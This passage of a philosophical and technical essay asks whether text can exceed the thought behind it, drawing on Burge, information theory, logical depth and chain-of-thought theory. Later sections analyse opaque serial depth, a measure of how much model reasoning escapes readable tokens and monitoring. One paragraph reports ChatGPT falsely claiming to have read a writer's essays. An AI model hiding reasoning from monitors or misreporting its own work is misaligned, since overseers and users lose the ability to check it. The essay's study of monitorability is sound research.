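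Burge next imagines the same man, with exactly the same body, experiences and history of hearing and saying the word, in a community where people also use "arthritis" for other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh. What he tells his doctor there is true. Burge concludes that the man in that community has no beliefs about arthritis, since neither he nor anyone he learned from has a word that means what "arthritis" means in ours. Everything inside him is the same in both cases, yet the contents of his thoughts differ.

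Hilary Putnam, another American philosopher, had made a similar point about trees. He said he could not tell an elm from a beech, but when he said "elm" he was still talking about elms, because he relied on other English speakers who could tell the difference. The sentence "There is an elm in the garden" distinguishes elms from beeches, even though the only difference Putnam knew between the two trees was their names.

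Both cases cast doubt on the premise that a speaker draws every distinction his sentence expresses. The patient's sentence is about a disease of the joints, but he did not know that the disease was limited to joints. One could defend the premise with Burge's view that the community fixes the content of the patient's thought as well as that of his words. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Foundations of Mind*, a review of Burge's essays, uses this view to correct Putnam, who had declared that "'meanings' just ain't in the head". On Burge's view, the meaning is in the patient's head, but what makes it that meaning is partly outside. If that is right, his thought is about arthritis just as his sentence is, and the sentence expresses no more than the thought does.

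Burge's view now has wide support. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)* attributes its appeal to the fact that people can think about electrons, water or sofas without knowing everything about what these things are. The view preserves the ceiling claim but has a serious drawback. Two men who are identical inside can have thoughts with different contents, so part of the content gives no information about what is going on inside either of them. The patient thinks about a disease of the joints but cannot use the restriction to joints in his reasoning, which is why he worries about his thigh.

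Michael McKinsey questions whether Burge's example shows that the contents of beliefs depend on a person's community. Brian Loar argued in the 1980s that it leaves out something important about how the patient understands the disease. Suppose the patient also learns the French word "arthrite" and that "arthrite" affects only joints, but doesn't realise that the word means "arthritis". He could then believe that he has arthritis in his thigh and be certain that he has no "arthrite" there. The two words have the same public meaning but play different parts in his thinking. If we count only the distinctions that he could use himself, his English sentence contains a distinction that his thought lacks, and the ceiling claim is false of that sentence.

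### Meaning that the reader supplies

Putnam opened *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) with an ant that crawls across sand and happens to leave a line that looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. He denied that the ant had depicted Churchill, since it had never seen him and did not intend to depict anything. Likewise, if the trail happened to spell out Churchill's name, a passer-by would be able to read it, but there would be no thought about Churchill behind it.

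A defender of the ceiling claim can say that the ant has expressed nothing, so the claim does not apply to it. This time the defence barely weakens the claim, because meaningful text so rarely appears by accident. A typist hitting the 26 letters and the space bar at random would produce the 17 characters of "Winston Churchill" about once in 2 × 10²⁴ attempts, and a coherent paragraph would be far rarer. Anyone who finds a whole page of good sense can therefore safely rule out accident. Length does not rule out recitation, though, because a child who can memorise one proof can memorise another.

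ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s, is a harder case. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist. The program searched the user's sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it, swapped words such as "my" and "your", and put the pieces into a template. When a woman typed that her boyfriend had made her come there, ELIZA replied, "Your boyfriend made you come here." If it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on." Weizenbaum was startled to find that people confided in it. His secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she used it.

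Someone in that frame of mind may read "Your boyfriend made you come here" as a tactful hint that she resents being pushed around. She supplies that hint herself, and a competent reader would not count it as part of what the words say, so the defender can set it aside. That leaves the plain statement that her boyfriend made her come. Even this is more than ELIZA could represent, because the program stored nothing about boyfriends or about making someone do something. It had a string of characters and a rule for rearranging them. The content came from the woman, who had just typed it, and from Weizenbaum, who had written the frames. In this respect ELIZA is more like the reciting child than the ant, and we again find the missing thought by tracing where the words came from.

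### Finding the thought in the words

Heinrich von Kleist, a German writer, described how people can start speaking before their thoughts are clear, even when they aren't borrowing someone else's words. In an essay of about 1805 on the gradual formation of thoughts while speaking, he advised a friend that if he could not solve a problem by thinking about it, he should talk about it to the next person he met. Kleist used to do this with his sister, who did not have to know the answer. He would begin with only a vague idea related to what he was looking for, and needing to finish the sentence he had started made the idea clear by the time he reached the end.

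Kleist's most famous example is a speech of June 1789. The French king had ordered the newly formed National Assembly to disperse, and an official came to ask whether the members had heard the order. The Count of Mirabeau replied that they had, then declared, with growing confidence, that they represented the nation and would leave only at the point of a bayonet. Kleist was certain that Mirabeau had no thought of bayonets when he began speaking. Many writers similarly say that they don't know what they think until they have written it down.

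If Kleist was right, a finished speech can contain more than the speaker had in mind when he began. This is consistent with the ceiling claim if we compare each phrase with what the speaker was thinking as he said it, and the whole speech with the whole course of his thinking. Mirabeau, for example, was thinking of bayonets by the time he said "bayonet". But then "the thought behind the speech" can't be a single state of mind that was complete before the speech started.

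The thought behind a sentence may not be a single state at any time. In *Learning Matters*, Margolis and Laurence (2011) imagine a dancer who has missed a class and tries to learn Maxwell's Rant, a Scottish country dance of eight figures, by watching from the side. She makes a first attempt at representing the dance, then watches again and corrects her mistakes, until she realises that she has left out only one figure, just before the end. At that point she knows what the dance is, although she has not yet run through the whole sequence in her mind. Margolis and Laurence use the example against Fodor, who by 2008 had come to believe that people can't learn even complex concepts, because testing a hypothesis about a concept requires already having the concept. But the dancer does all her testing before she puts the final concept together.

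Now suppose she keeps her notes on a card and corrects them one figure at a time. The finished card describes all eight figures in order, though she may never have had all eight in mind at once. The card is then more complex than any one of her thoughts, but not more complex than all her thoughts that evening taken together. People constantly do this when they write things down. Very few mathematicians can hold a long proof of their own in mind at once, but nobody doubts that their thinking produced it.

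A text may also have consequences that its writer never noticed. Euclid's few starting assumptions imply theorems that nobody proved for another two thousand years. These theorems don't refute the ceiling claim, because a sentence doesn't express everything that follows from it. A competent reader of Euclid's assumptions doesn't take him to be stating the theorems, so they are not part of the expressed content.

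### What complex words are evidence of

A sentence can't be more complex than the thought behind it when the speaker understands the content and puts it into words herself, provided that we count all the thinking she did along the way. It can be more complex when the content comes from someone she is copying, from experts in her community or from the person reading her. Before we infer a complicated thought from complicated words, we need some reason to believe that the complications are the speaker's own. Asking new questions is usually the best way to find out. The child can't apply Euclid's argument to a new list of primes, and the patient's question about his thigh shows which part of the meaning of "arthritis" he was missing. The same caution applies to a language model, which has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, whether or not its words have any meaning of their own.

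Even where the ceiling claim holds, a sentence can misreport the thought behind it, because the claim concerns only how complex the thought is. A chess player may spend ten minutes calculating variations and then say she moved her knight because she liked the look of it. Her statement is far simpler than her thinking, as the claim allows, but it is false. In the notation used earlier, |D(S)| ≤ |D(T)| does not imply D(S) ⊆ D(T). A sentence that contains twenty distinctions can share none of them with a thought that contains a thousand.

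In the argument's third step, the thought that contains everything in the sentence is the thought the sentence expresses, which need not be the thought it is about. The argument therefore shows less than it may seem to. Suppose a manager turns down a job applicant because she dislikes his accent, then writes him a careful page about his lack of experience and two gaps in his employment history. She may even believe what she writes. She had to think of every reason on the page to write it, so the page is no more complex than the thinking that went into it. The applicant can infer from it that she gave some thought to his employment history, but if he relies on it to explain why she rejected him, he will be wrong.

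## Measuring the complexity of a text and of the process that wrote it

In the argument for the ceiling claim, complexity meant the number of distinctions in a sentence or in the thought behind it. Mathematicians and computer scientists have more exact measures, and whether the claim is true depends on which one we use. If we measure information about a subject, words never carry more than the internal states that produced them, as long as we count all those states. If complexity is the length of the shortest description, a text can be more complex than the plan behind it. If it is the number of steps that must happen one after another, a text can be more complex than any single forward pass of a language model, but not more complex than the whole run.

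### Information

Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory in 1948, measured information by how much a message reduces the receiver's uncertainty. Suppose a parcel is in one of eight lockers, all equally likely. Three well-chosen yes/no questions are enough to find it, so a message that gives the locker's number carries three bits of information. In general, learning something that had probability p provides log₂(1/p) bits, which is 3 when p = 1/8.

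The mutual information between two things, written I(X;T), is the average number of bits that someone gains about X by learning T. Suppose X causes an internal state H, H causes a text T, and X has no other way of affecting T. Then

I(X;T) ≤ I(X;H)

By the data processing inequality, the words a system produces from its internal state can't carry more information about X than the state did.

Let X be the parcel's locker, and suppose an attendant knows which one it is, so I(X;H) is three bits. She may say only "yes" or "no", so her answer conveys at most one bit. If we ask whether the parcel is in lockers 1 to 4, either answer leaves four possibilities. If we ask only about locker 1, a "yes" gives us all three bits, but the answer is "no" seven times in eight, and the average gain is about 0.54 bits.

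The inequality follows from an equation that holds under the same conditions:

I(X;H) = I(X;T) + I(X;H | T)

The last term is what someone who has already heard the words could still learn about X by inspecting the internal state. For the attendant and the evenly split question, the equation is 3 = 1 + 2. The last term can't be negative, so the words never carry more than the state does, which is the ceiling claim applied to information about X. The partiality claim is that the last term is greater than zero, which the mathematics doesn't guarantee. The term is zero if the attendant is allowed to say the locker's number, because the words then leave out nothing about where the parcel is.

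If the attendant always lies, her answer still carries one bit of information, because anyone who knows she always lies can reverse it. Mutual information measures how useful words are as evidence, not whether they are true.

Now suppose that after answering she tosses a coin ten times and reads out the results. There are 2,048 messages she might produce, and only eight things she might know about the parcel. If we measured complexity by variety, her message would be far more complex than her knowledge, but it still carries only one bit about the parcel. The random draw that selects each token has a similar effect in a language model. The same question can produce thousands of differently worded answers, and the differences between them need not reflect any difference in how the network represented the question. (Each drawn token then becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the run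 as a whole does come to contain the results of the draws.)

The inequality requires that X have no other way of affecting the text, a condition that is easy to overlook. Three attendants might each know the answer to a different yes/no question about the parcel and take turns writing one word on a card. The finished card may carry three bits, although no attendant ever had more than one. The inequality holds for the three together but not for any one of them. A language model also writes one token at a time, and the numbers it computes for the newest token may carry only a little of what the whole page conveys.

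The amount of information in a text also depends on what the reader already knows. Suppose Alan asks Barb whether she is going to this year's party and she says, "Same as last year." Alan learns whether she is going because he remembers what she did last year, but a stranger learns nothing about her plans. This is a numerical version of underdeterminacy, since the same words carry different amounts of information in different contexts. The inequality holds for Alan too, as long as we take his memory into account on both sides.

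### Storage and content

A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits. An activation of 4,000 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, can hold 64,000 bits, as much as about 3,850 tokens. *Reflections on Neuralese*, an essay about models that reason without words, notes that the step from the last layer to a single token loses almost all of the information in that layer. ("Neuralese" is an informal name for a network's internal vectors when it reasons with them.) This looks like very strong support for the partiality claim.

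But these figures describe an activation's storage capacity, and its content could be a small fraction of that. A 64,000-bit file, for example, may contain an essay or only zeros. Many of the numbers in an activation may repeat what others already encode. The last digits of each number may also have no effect on what the network does next, in which case the usual theories of representation would not count them as representing anything.

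*Reflections on Neuralese* describes an experiment that gives a hint about how small. Researchers trained GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, to reason by feeding its final activation straight back in, without turning it into a token. That activation has 768 numbers, which at 16 bits each gives it nearly 800 times the capacity of a token. The retrained model did about as well as before with between a tenth and a third as many reasoning steps, a real gain but far less than 800-fold. The gain doesn't measure content, because it also depends on how well the training worked, and a better method might have saved more steps.

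Tokens rarely use their full capacity either. A token carries 16.6 bits on average only if all 100,000 possible tokens are equally likely. If the network gives "be" a probability of 90% after "To be or not to", then seeing "be" gives a reader who knows those probabilities about 0.15 bits of information.

### The length of the shortest description

Shannon's measure needs a range of possible messages and their probabilities. In the 1960s, the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov helped develop a measure that applies to a single text. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text, K(T), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints exactly that text and then stops. A million sevens in a row have a very low complexity because a short program can print them. A million digits from throws of a ten-sided die almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list itself, which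 takes about 3.3 million bits. Switching programming languages changes K(T) by at most a fixed amount, whatever the text, as the American physicist Charles Bennett explains in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself* (2012).

For a language model, this gives a ceiling at once:

K(T) ≤ |M| + |P| + |S| + c

Here |M| is the size of the model, including all its weights (the connection strengths learned in training), |P| is the size of the prompt, and |S| is the size of the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its apparently random draws. The small constant c is the size of the instructions for combining them. Running the model on that prompt with that seed produces the text, so the model, prompt, seed and instructions together describe the text, and its shortest description can't be longer than their combined size.

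The upper limit is valid but so high that it is almost useless. A model with 27 billion weights, at 16 bits each, takes up 432 billion bits. A 100,000-word novel takes up about five million bits uncompressed. The limit is therefore about 90,000 times the greatest complexity a novel of that length could have. It would also hold if the model had copied the novel from its training data or had written gibberish.

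We could get a tighter limit by taking the model and the prompt as given. Specifying the text then requires at most the seed and a few instructions. If the program always picks the most probable token, it needs no seed, and a hundred-page proof adds almost no information to its prompt. In the same sense, Euclid's theorems add nothing to his starting assumptions. Deriving the theorems took a great deal of work, which the length of a description does not measure.

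The ceiling claim fails on this measure if the thought does not include the seed. Suppose a user asks for a thousand random digits, and the program picks each one at random, with equal probability. The phrase "write a thousand random digits" fully describes the plan, but the digits themselves take about 3,300 bits to describe. The digits are therefore more complex than the plan, although nobody would say that they express a deeper thought.

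A thought that contains everything in a sentence may be less complex than the sentence. For example, a short program can print every number with up to a thousand digits by counting from zero, so the full list has a low Kolmogorov complexity. But nearly every number on the list is far more complex than the list itself, because picking it out takes more than 3,000 bits.

The digits of pi present the opposite difficulty. They look random, and ordinary compression software can shrink them no further than it shrinks random digits, yet a program of a few lines can print as many of them as anyone wants. A reader who didn't recognise them might think that a very elaborate process had produced them. There is no general way to avoid this mistake, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every text. Finding a short description puts an upper limit on a text's complexity, but failing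 to find one is very little proof that none exists.

Bennett rejects Kolmogorov complexity as a measure of organisation because coin tosses score so highly on it. In Bennett's view, an organised object differs from a random one because it contains evidence of a long history.

### Logical depth

Bennett's alternative, logical depth, is roughly the time a computer needs to produce an object from its shortest description, or from one nearly as short. A million sevens are shallow because the program that prints them finishes quickly. A million throws of a die are also shallow, because their shortest description is the list itself and the computer only has to copy it out. A table of the correct result for every chess position with seven or fewer pieces is probably very deep. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and in principle determine every entry, but working out all the entries takes an enormous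 amount of computing.

A program could print the chess table quickly by storing all of it, so the exact definition has to deal with programs that are fast only because they are long. An object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in less time than d could itself be shortened by at least s bits. Bennett treats the shortest program as the most plausible explanation of an object, and each extra bit as an ad hoc assumption. On this view, claiming that a deep object came about quickly means assuming a large coincidence.

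Logical depth obeys what Bennett calls the slow growth law. A fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast process that involves chance can do so only with low probability. Bennett gives the example of a flask of sterile broth, which won't quickly become a culture of bacteria by itself but soon will if someone adds one bacterium. The bacterium is already deep because it took billions of years to evolve, and its growth in the flask adds little depth. *Feasible Depth* (Doty and Moser, 2007) proves versions of the law for two more limited kinds of computation.

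The slow growth law resembles the ceiling claim. Barring rare luck, a deep text must come from a long computation or from something already deep. But the system that wrote the text may not have done the long computation itself. If a language model quickly writes a deep text, the depth came from its prompt or from its weights, which are the product of long training on what people had written. The model may then be like the child who recites Euclid's proof.

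A short text can't be deep. "Yes" can be produced by an instruction to print "yes", which is short and quick to run, even if the system spent a month calculating the answer. So although depth can show that a text has a long computational history, a shallow text may have one too.

### What a model gains by writing out its steps

Computer scientists can compare a model's text with its internal work more directly by counting the steps that have to happen in order. Some jobs go faster when they are divided among more people. A thousand volunteers can count a thousand piles of ballots in the time it takes to count one, and then combine the totals. Other jobs can't be divided up. One example is to square a number, keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, and then repeat the process with the result. Each step needs the result of the one before. Starting from 3 and dividing by 77 gives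 3, 9, 4, 16, 25. When the fixed number is very large and nobody knows its factors, there is no known way to reach the thousandth result without going through most of the others.

A forward pass can do millions of calculations side by side, but only as many in sequence as the model's layers allow. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on earlier proofs that a transformer which answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, those that fairly simple circuits can solve without getting deeper as the input gets longer. A circuit here is a network of elementary operations, such as "both of these are true" or "most of these are true", and its depth is the longest path from input to output. If some widely held conjectures are correct, TC⁰ leaves out several ordinary problems, such as working out whether one can get from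 one place to another in a large network of one-way streets.

Merrill and Sabharwal then asked what a transformer can do if it writes some tokens before it answers. Their main result is a pair of limits on CoT(t), the set of problems that some transformer can solve by writing t tokens:

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME*(t² + n²)

Writing t tokens is enough to solve any problem that a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer, can solve in a number of steps proportional to t. It is never enough to solve a problem that takes the machine more than about t² + n² steps, where n is the length of the input and small logarithmic factors are ignored. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) gives the same two limits.

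A few written tokens add little to what a transformer can solve. If the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, about ten tokens for an input of a thousand, a transformer still can't solve the street problem, assuming the usual conjectures hold. If the number grows in proportion to the input's length, a transformer can imitate any finite-state machine, a device that reads its input one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed set of states it is in. If the number can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time, which covers most of what people regard as practical computing.

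*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) outlines the usual proof, in which each token records one step of the imaginary Turing machine, including the symbol it wrote on its tape and the direction it moved. On the next pass, the network adds up all the earlier moves to find where the machine is now. It then looks back to the last time the machine was there, reads the symbol it wrote, and works out the next step. The network has to carry out only one step of the machine per pass because the earlier steps are recorded in the text.

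Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, reached a similar result with more realistic arithmetic. Real computers round numbers to a fixed number of digits, which makes a single pass even weaker because it can't reliably take a majority vote over a long input. But a transformer of fixed depth that writes T tokens can solve any problem that a circuit of T elementary operations can solve.

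Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on four tasks. One was to add numbers and find the remainder after division, which can be done in parallel. A single layer was enough to tell whether a sum was odd or even. The other tasks were repeated squaring, working out the output of a given circuit, and combining a long series of shuffles of the same few objects. On these three, models that answered immediately either needed many layers or failed, while models that wrote out their steps succeeded once they had more than a few layers.

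When complexity means depth, whether the ceiling claim is true depends on what counts as the thought behind a text. Suppose a model with a hundred layers squares a large number a thousand times and writes down every result. Each step depends on the one before, and as far as anyone knows, no single pass through a hundred layers could do them all. So if the thought is one forward pass, the text is deeper than the thought and the claim is false. If the thought is the whole run, the claim is true, because the run carried out every step.

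A long series of written steps can still exaggerate the depth that the job required. With the shuffles, for example, one person can combine the first shuffle with the second while another combines the third with the fourth, and so on. The team then keeps combining the results in pairs until one remains, so a thousand shuffles take only ten rounds. A network with enough layers could therefore find the final arrangement in one pass and then write out all thousand intermediate arrangements. The number of rounds grows with the number of shuffles, so a network of fixed depth should eventually fail, but the theorems don't establish the length at which a particular model will fail.

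The theorems also concern what some transformer could do with ideal weights, which training may not find. They don't establish whether the written tokens mean what they appear to mean. Li and colleagues mention earlier findings that worked examples containing incorrect reasoning can still improve a model's answers, and they suggest that the form of a chain of thought may matter at least as much as its content. A model needs somewhere to record its intermediate results, but it could record them in a private shorthand. Experiments in which models write meaningless filler before answering raise the same doubt.

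### How much can happen between two readable words

If long calculations have to pass through the text, how long can a calculation be before it has to? Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this length the system's opaque serial depth. They represent the whole run as a circuit and mark the points a person can read, which for an ordinary language model are the tokens. The opaque serial depth is the longest chain of operations between one readable point and the next.

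Each operation in the circuit can either combine two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or apply a function to one number. If different circuits compute the same thing, the shallowest one counts, so unnecessary steps don't increase the measured depth. The circuit must also be of a reasonable size, because otherwise almost any calculation would count as shallow: a circuit could use a huge table listing the correct output for every possible input.

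Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the count with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output.

1. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and then replaces the result with zero if it is negative. The four units work side by side, so this takes 2 steps.
2. Each unit in the second layer multiplies the four results by weights (1 step), adds them up (2 steps, because it can add two pairs at once and then add the two sums), and replaces negative results with zero (1 step). This makes 4.
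3. The output multiplies four numbers by weights and adds them up, which takes 3 steps.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Adding n numbers takes only about log₂ n rounds, so widening a network increases its depth far less than adding layers does.

They did the same calculation by hand for Gemma 3, a family of openly available models from Google. The depth is at most 4,490 for the smallest model, which has a billion weights, and at most 11,662 for the largest, which has 27 billion. The limit for the smallest model is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the text, so doubling the length adds only eight steps.

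The absolute numbers depend heavily on the counting rules. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses a slightly different definition, in which any function of two 32-bit numbers can count as one operation, and gets a depth of 1,954 for the same billion-weight model. Comparisons between models are more informative when the same rules are used for each. By Redwood's count, no openly available model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and at recent rates of growth the depth of such models would take three or four years to double.

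Opaque serial depth, like the size of an activation, only limits how much thought could happen. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets a depth of about 12,200 just from a routine that repeatedly rescales sets of 16 numbers. Redwood considers this a flaw in its own definition, because such a simple routine could hardly contain hidden reasoning. The measure also ignores how much a network does in parallel. A network may process thousands of considerations in a single pass and write none of them down, so a low opaque serial depth limits what the text can leave out only when the work must be done in sequence.

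### Models that reason without words

The depth stays low because an ordinary transformer can't start again from its first layer without turning its results into tokens. The best-known way round this is latent reasoning, the method that the retrained GPT-2 used. For a model with L layers, activations of D numbers and a text of T tokens, the depth of an ordinary transformer grows roughly as

L × (log T + log D)

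With latent reasoning, it grows roughly as

L × N × (log T + log D)

where N is the number of reasoning steps that the model takes without writing. On Redwood's figures, a model the size of the smallest Gemma 3 would reach a depth of nearly two million after a thousand such steps.

| Design | What passes along without becoming readable text | What makes the depth grow |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Activations within one forward pass | More layers |
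| Looped transformer | The output of a block of layers, which goes through the same block again | More loops |
| Recurrent network | A state that each token hands on to the next | More layers and, in general, more tokens |
| Latent reasoning | The final activation, which becomes the next input | More layers, multiplied by more unwritten steps |
| Opaque long-term memory | Stored activations that the model reads and rewrites | Every further use, without any fixed limit |

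Some recurrent networks are shallower than they look. Mamba, for example, usually processes one token at a time and passes on an unreadable state, but the same calculation can be done largely in parallel. Because depth is measured by the shallowest circuit that does the calculation, Redwood finds that Mamba is only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer.

The question became public in September 2026, when it emerged that OpenAI had used looping in part of its Astra model. Kahn (2026), in a *Fortune* article on safety experts' worries about Astra, explains that a looped transformer passes data through the same block of layers several times without producing text in between. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a four-layer network that runs its second and third layers three times. The data go through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, so the network raises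 no more concern about unwritten reasoning than an ordinary eight-layer network. A thousand loops would raise much more concern.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the depth of its current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra is still much closer to an ordinary transformer than to a model that reasons at length without words. A doubling would still matter, because at the ordinary rate of growth, depth would take three or four years to double. OpenAI also reported that Astra was less monitorable than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Redwood thinks greater depth may have contributed but says the cause is unclear. A change in training could also make a chain of thought less informative.

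### Whether the tokens are readable

All of these figures assume that a person can read the tokens. If the tokens didn't count as readable, an ordinary transformer's opaque serial depth would extend across its whole chain of thought, and would be as great as that of a model that reasons without words. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a precise definition of readability. They suggest judging it by testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the tokens alone, or by looking at how developers trained the model. A model that learned to write by imitating people will probably use words roughly as people do, because that helped it predict human text, but heavy training on getting answers right could gradually weaken this tendency.

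Redwood relies mainly on the training history, because it wants developers to be able to calculate a model's depth before they build it. It counts tokens as readable if the model first learned them from human-understandable material and its designers have not since turned them into a code for something else. Newly invented symbols don't count, even though each carries no more information than a word. Redwood accepts that a chain of thought that drifts into gibberish during ordinary training still counts as readable, so a model can have a low opaque serial depth even when nobody can follow what it writes.

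Even legible tokens may not explain anything. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a readable token is only a snapshot of part of a computation, and that a series of snapshots need not reveal the method that connects them. Their example is text diffusion models, which produce a whole passage at once and then revise it over many rounds. If each draft consists of ordinary words, the opaque serial depth is only that of a single round, but the drafts may not set out any reasoning. The program that added ten to every Catalan number before writing it down would also have a low opaque serial depth, because it did little work between one misleading number and the next.

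## Whether there is a thought behind a language model's text

The partiality claim and the ceiling claim are both about how a text compares with the thought behind it. We can assume that a person who wrote a text had some thought behind it, even if it was only about the letters on an optician's chart. But philosophers disagree about whether there is any thought behind a language model's text, and some doubt that the text means anything.

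### Text that only seems to mean something

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* argues that words have a literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models lack those intentions. Its main evidence comes from ambiguous words. Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Her listeners can see what it is, so they naturally take her to mean a cricket bat. The paper claims that most of us would still judge her statement false. If so, her intention determines which kind of bat her sentence is about, even though her listeners have a more sensible reading. The paper extends this to all words, because the same marks could belong to countless possible languages and something has to determine which one the writer is using.

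The intention can be modest, in that Sita doesn't have to think about the conventions of English as long as her concept of the flying mammal led her to say "bat". The paper denies that a model has even this modest intention. Training teaches it which tokens tend to follow which, and the same kind of network could have learned from protein sequences or brain scans instead. The paper adds that a model has a single list of numbers for "bat", whichever kind of bat the text is about.

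That last point is true only of the input. Stone and Stojnić cite evidence that after the network adjusts the lists to the surrounding text, they differ according to the sense of the word. So a model may well have something that works like Sita's two concepts. A defender of the argument could reply that sorting "bat" into two patterns of use falls far short of thinking about bats.

Another objection is that speakers can borrow meanings from their community, as Putnam did with "elm". The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen imagine Lucy, who had never heard of Peano until she read on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats the claim to her teacher, she says something false about a real Italian mathematician. She can refer to him because she got the name from people who use it for him, much as a language model did.

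The paper replies that borrowing also takes an intention. In an example from the American philosopher Saul Kripke, someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. When he uses the name for his pet, he isn't talking about the emperor, because he doesn't intend to use it as other people do. Borrowing can also pick out the wrong person. If a model learned "Muhammad" mostly from texts that use it for a famous boxer, the name's history won't make it refer to the customer in a message about a customer's credit score.

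On this view, model outputs seem meaningful because we pretend that a competent speaker produced them and choose the reading that would teach us the most. If a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals by mentioning bats, we take "bats" to mean the animals, because the sentence would otherwise be obviously false. A chain of thought would then report nothing, although it could be evidence of what happened in the network, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer is evidence of the temperature. The paper allows that a model might have something like beliefs about which tokens tend to occur together, so there could be a great deal behind a sentence about bats, though all of it would be about text.

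### Meaning without a speaker's intention

Stone and Stojnić argue that words don't need intentions behind them to have meaning, even when a person says them. Suppose a quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but slips and says "rats" instead of "cats". Her answer is false and she loses the point, even though she never intended to say "rats". Or suppose a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to his child but accidentally sends it to a nurse, who then carries out a test. It would be bizarre to tell the nurse that the message had no meaning.

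In their view, a word's identity depends on which item the speaker's language system selected and on the history that connects this item to earlier uses of the word. Convention then determines what the word means. The same conclusion follows about Sita, since she selected the word for the animal. The view also applies to chatbots, because training connects the items a model selects to the same history.

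Stone and Stojnić think that rules of language settle what even pronouns refer to, though pronouns seem to depend on the speaker's intention more than other words do. Their evidence includes the sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her," said without any stress on "her". People hear a mistake, as if the speaker had called Reagan "her", and they still hear it after the speaker explains that she meant Thatcher. If intentions fixed the reference, the explanation should have removed the problem. The example shows that a speaker's intention is sometimes not enough, though one kind of sentence can't show that rules settle every case.

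If meaning comes this easily, we can learn little from it about what produced the words. Stone and Stojnić imagine a program that finds relevant passages and stitches them together with simple paraphrases, and they hold that its sentences would mean exactly what a person's would. They also discuss the writer Amanda Guinzburg, who in 2025 asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT assured her that it was reading every word, though it had not opened the links, and it praised lines that did not appear in the essay. We can call its assurances false only because they meant something, but their meaning was no guide to how ChatGPT had produced them.

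Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, explore another way words can have meaning without a speaker. If a page about Shakespeare falls out of a book and into a malfunctioning photocopier, the copy is still about Shakespeare, though nobody meant to make it, because it derives its meaning from the original. A model's sentences are often new, so they can't derive their meaning in quite this way. But suppose a simple program takes "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and replaces the name with another from its files. The result, "Barack Obama was born in 1564", is false but makes sense, because the words come from meaningful texts and the program preserves the sentence's structure.

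Lederman and Mahowald propose that a language model's sentences have derived meaning because the model reliably turns intelligible training text into intelligible output, and would presumably produce gibberish if it had learned from gibberish. Grammar alone would not be enough, because a sentence can be grammatical and still be nonsense, as in "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail." A program that drew words at random would not be reliable in this way, since it would produce a sensible sentence only by luck.

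*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* objects that models respond only to statistical patterns that happen to accompany intelligibility. Suppose a community spoke a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. A model trained on its writing would end up with the same weights and produce the same text as one trained on ours. But a photocopier would also make the same marks from that community's books as from ours, and the paper accepts that photocopies have meaning. Its better point is that models, unlike photocopiers, rearrange the text.

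The rearranging affects the ceiling claim. When a child recites Euclid's proof without understanding it, the thought the child lacks is one Euclid had. When a program writes "Barack Obama was born in 1564", people have already thought about Obama and about that year, but perhaps nobody had connected the two. If so, and if the program has no thoughts, the sentence expresses something nobody had thought before it was written.

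Lederman and Mahowald doubt that derived meaning explains everything. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person, and give facts about them without revealing who it was. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name appears to refer to Robespierre, but probably no earlier text had used it for him, in which case the model can't have copied the reference. They suggest the simplest explanation is that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre.

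Stone and Stojnić reply with the example of a friend who plays the same game but is hazy about French history. He means to describe another revolutionary, Paul Barras, but gives facts that fit Robespierre. His text is still about Robespierre, so the reference doesn't depend on what he intended. This seems right about reference, but it doesn't explain how GPT-4 kept to the facts of Robespierre's life without ever writing his name, which it presumably did by keeping track of him somewhere in the network.

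### Whether models have beliefs

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that we should explain such behaviour as we would explain a person's. They start from what they take to be a plain observation, that ChatGPT understands and answers questions. They then add some ordinary connections: anything that reliably answers questions on a subject knows about it, anything that knows something believes it, answering is an action, actions come from intentions, and intentions involve goals. They conclude that a chatbot has a mind, with understanding, knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals.

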